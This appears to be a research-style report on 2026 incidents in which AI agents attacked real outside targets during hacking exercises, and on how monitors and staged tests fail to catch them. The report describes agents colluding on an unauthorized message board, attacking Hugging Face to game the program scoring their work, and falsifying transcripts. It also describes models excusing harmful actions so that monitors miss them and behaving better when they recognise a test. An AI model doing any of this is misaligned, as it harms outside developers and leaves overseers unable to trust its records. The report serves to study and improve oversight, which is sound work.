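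This kind of reasoning can mislead monitors. Anthropic concluded that its offline monitor would probably have missed a similar incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. In the replays, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. In Anthropic's auditing game, by contrast, one planted saboteur wrote about its "actual hidden goal." A monitor could score well on transcripts like that one and still miss an agent that has convinced itself its target is fake.

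Developers can test for this by planting transcripts in which the agent does something harmful but explains it as a legitimate part of its job, along with harmless transcripts that contain similar explanations.

### A staged test built from the incident

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether the attack was a fluke. They had an automated system write 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises in which the agent had already tried and failed several times. They then ran each model 200 to 500 times and counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

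| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
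| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The last column matters for prediction. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it ran into or expected obstacles, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier.

Mythos 5 misbehaved much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the test, as it did in the real incident. But the test didn't reproduce the real rates. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action of any kind in 21% of the real runs, while 60% of the staged runs reached the most serious stage. One likely reason is that the staged runs all began after repeated failure. The real runs also weren't independent, since one agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

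Matching the order of two models is weak evidence, because the researchers designed the test after the incident. New models will provide a fairer check. UK AISI ran the exercises on GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. If GPT-6 Astra later misbehaves more than its predecessors in comparable real work, the exercises will have predicted it correctly.

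### When a model recognizes the test

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, which could mean that Anthropic's training had improved. They were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing them. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test, whether or not it says so.

An agent that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, so its score can understate how often it would misbehave at work. With r as the share of test runs in which the model recognizes the test,

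measured rate = (1 − r) × rate when unaware + r × rate when aware

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of tests and attacks in 1% of all tests, it attacks in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognize. Recognizing tests also makes a perfect score less reassuring. Opus 5.5 delivered no attack in 300 runs, which would normally put its true attack rate below about 1.2%. If it had recognized the test in 270 of those runs, only the other 30 would be evidence of how it behaves when unaware, and they would be compatible with an attack rate as high as 12%.

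Nobody can measure r directly. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterward about the purpose of the exercise, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but counting only what a model writes unprompted could still seriously underestimate how often it recognizes a test.

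Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit the newer models' lower attack rates to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Both could contribute, and to separate their effects, an experiment would have to change one without changing the other. Anthropic's saboteur audit has the same limit, since its conclusion doesn't extend to models that behave well when they recognize a test.

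Suspecting a test doesn't always improve a model's behavior. In Lynch and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test more often than any other model and also sabotaged the most. It sabotaged covertly in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced a suspicion and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An agent can also believe that its surroundings are simulated without believing that anyone is testing its values. That belief could make it attack more, because a simulated victim can't be hurt. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. But testers can't dismiss such attacks, because agents sometimes say that real surroundings are simulated too. Mythos 5 called a real maintainer simulated, and OpenAI has found that 0.76% of its internal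 deployment traffic contains statements that the surroundings are simulated.

Studies of real work, such as the one of 8,600 coding sessions, largely avoid this problem because the agents aren't in a test. However, developers can't use them before a model's release to learn how it will behave.

### Seven hundred agents and no monitor

The largest incident of July 2026 took place inside OpenAI. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, each supposedly isolated from the others. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

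Starting on July 8, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, mostly on July 11. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, although they recognized that it was unethical and outside their task. They reasoned that the information would help the group, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. Mythos 5, by contrast, had often persuaded itself that its target wasn't real. A monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for admissions would therefore probably have done much better on the OpenAI agents than on Mythos 5.

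OpenAI's monitors did not run on those evaluations, so they can't have exposed the attack. The outside investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry, so it doesn't establish who noticed the attack first, when, or by what signal. It is also unclear whether anyone stopped the agents. Activity fell sharply on July 12 when many of their runs ended, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended at once. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* dates OpenAI's security disclosure to July 21. The clearest documented warning remains the unauthorized board that an OpenAI team noticed in late May.

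Even a very weak monitor might have caught the attack. If it had a 1% chance of flagging each of the 700 attacking agents, and its misses were independent, it would have had a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one. The real chance would be lower, because agents that share a model and a message board also use the same excuses, so the misses would be correlated. But a monitor's hit rate in a staged test doesn't predict what it will catch in real use if it is switched off there.

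Outside reviewers later found gaps in what OpenAI's monitoring covered. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. That should cover a repeat of the July exercises with its strongest models, but the statement does not extend to weaker models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack.

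The staged tests described so far would also have been a poor model of the agents' behavior, because most give a monitor one transcript from one agent. On the message board, some agents handed out assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A single transcript might contain only one odd request, whose meaning would depend on what hundreds of other agents were doing. AISI's study of cheating involved similar motives, but news of it came out after the attack.

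The record was also less dependable than in a staged test. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified actions, all on a small scale. The agents wanted to deceive the scoring program rather than people, but a monitor that reads only the recorded actions would still have seen some that never happened. These figures are approximate because the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

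A more realistic test would put many agents in a shared environment, give some of them impossible tasks and plant a few messages that propose cheating. Impossible tasks are especially important to include because they also contributed to misbehavior at AISI, where faulty instructions sometimes led agents to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. But some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

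### The incidents that come to light

Companies know only about the incidents that somebody found. Odd network traffic revealed AISI's, and Anthropic found its own by searching old transcripts. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January 2026, which went unnoticed for about seven months until staff came across it while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is good evidence that Anthropic has few undiscovered incidents of the same kind. But finding all four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 40%, and all four came from cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The scan would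 also have missed an agent that falsified results without accessing the internet.

AISI has also been looking for old cases. It had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by its August announcement, according to iTnews.

Known incidents therefore overrepresent behavior that leaves traces outside the company or matches what investigators search for. This limits how much a developer can learn by running a monitor on known incidents. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents in a year. Twenty affect outsiders, and the company finds out about 80% of those. The other 80 stay inside the company, and it finds out about only 5% of them.

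| | All incidents | Known incidents | Monitor's hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects outsiders | 20 | 16 | 90% |
| Stays inside the company | 80 | 4 | 30% |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 42% of all, 78% of known |

The monitor would flag 78% of the known incidents but only 42% of all incidents, even though none of them were staged. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of incident would reveal the monitor's weakness, but the 30% rate for incidents inside the company would be very uncertain because only four are known. A random sample of ordinary sessions would avoid the bias toward known incidents, but even a very large sample might contain nothing like the attack on Hugging Face.
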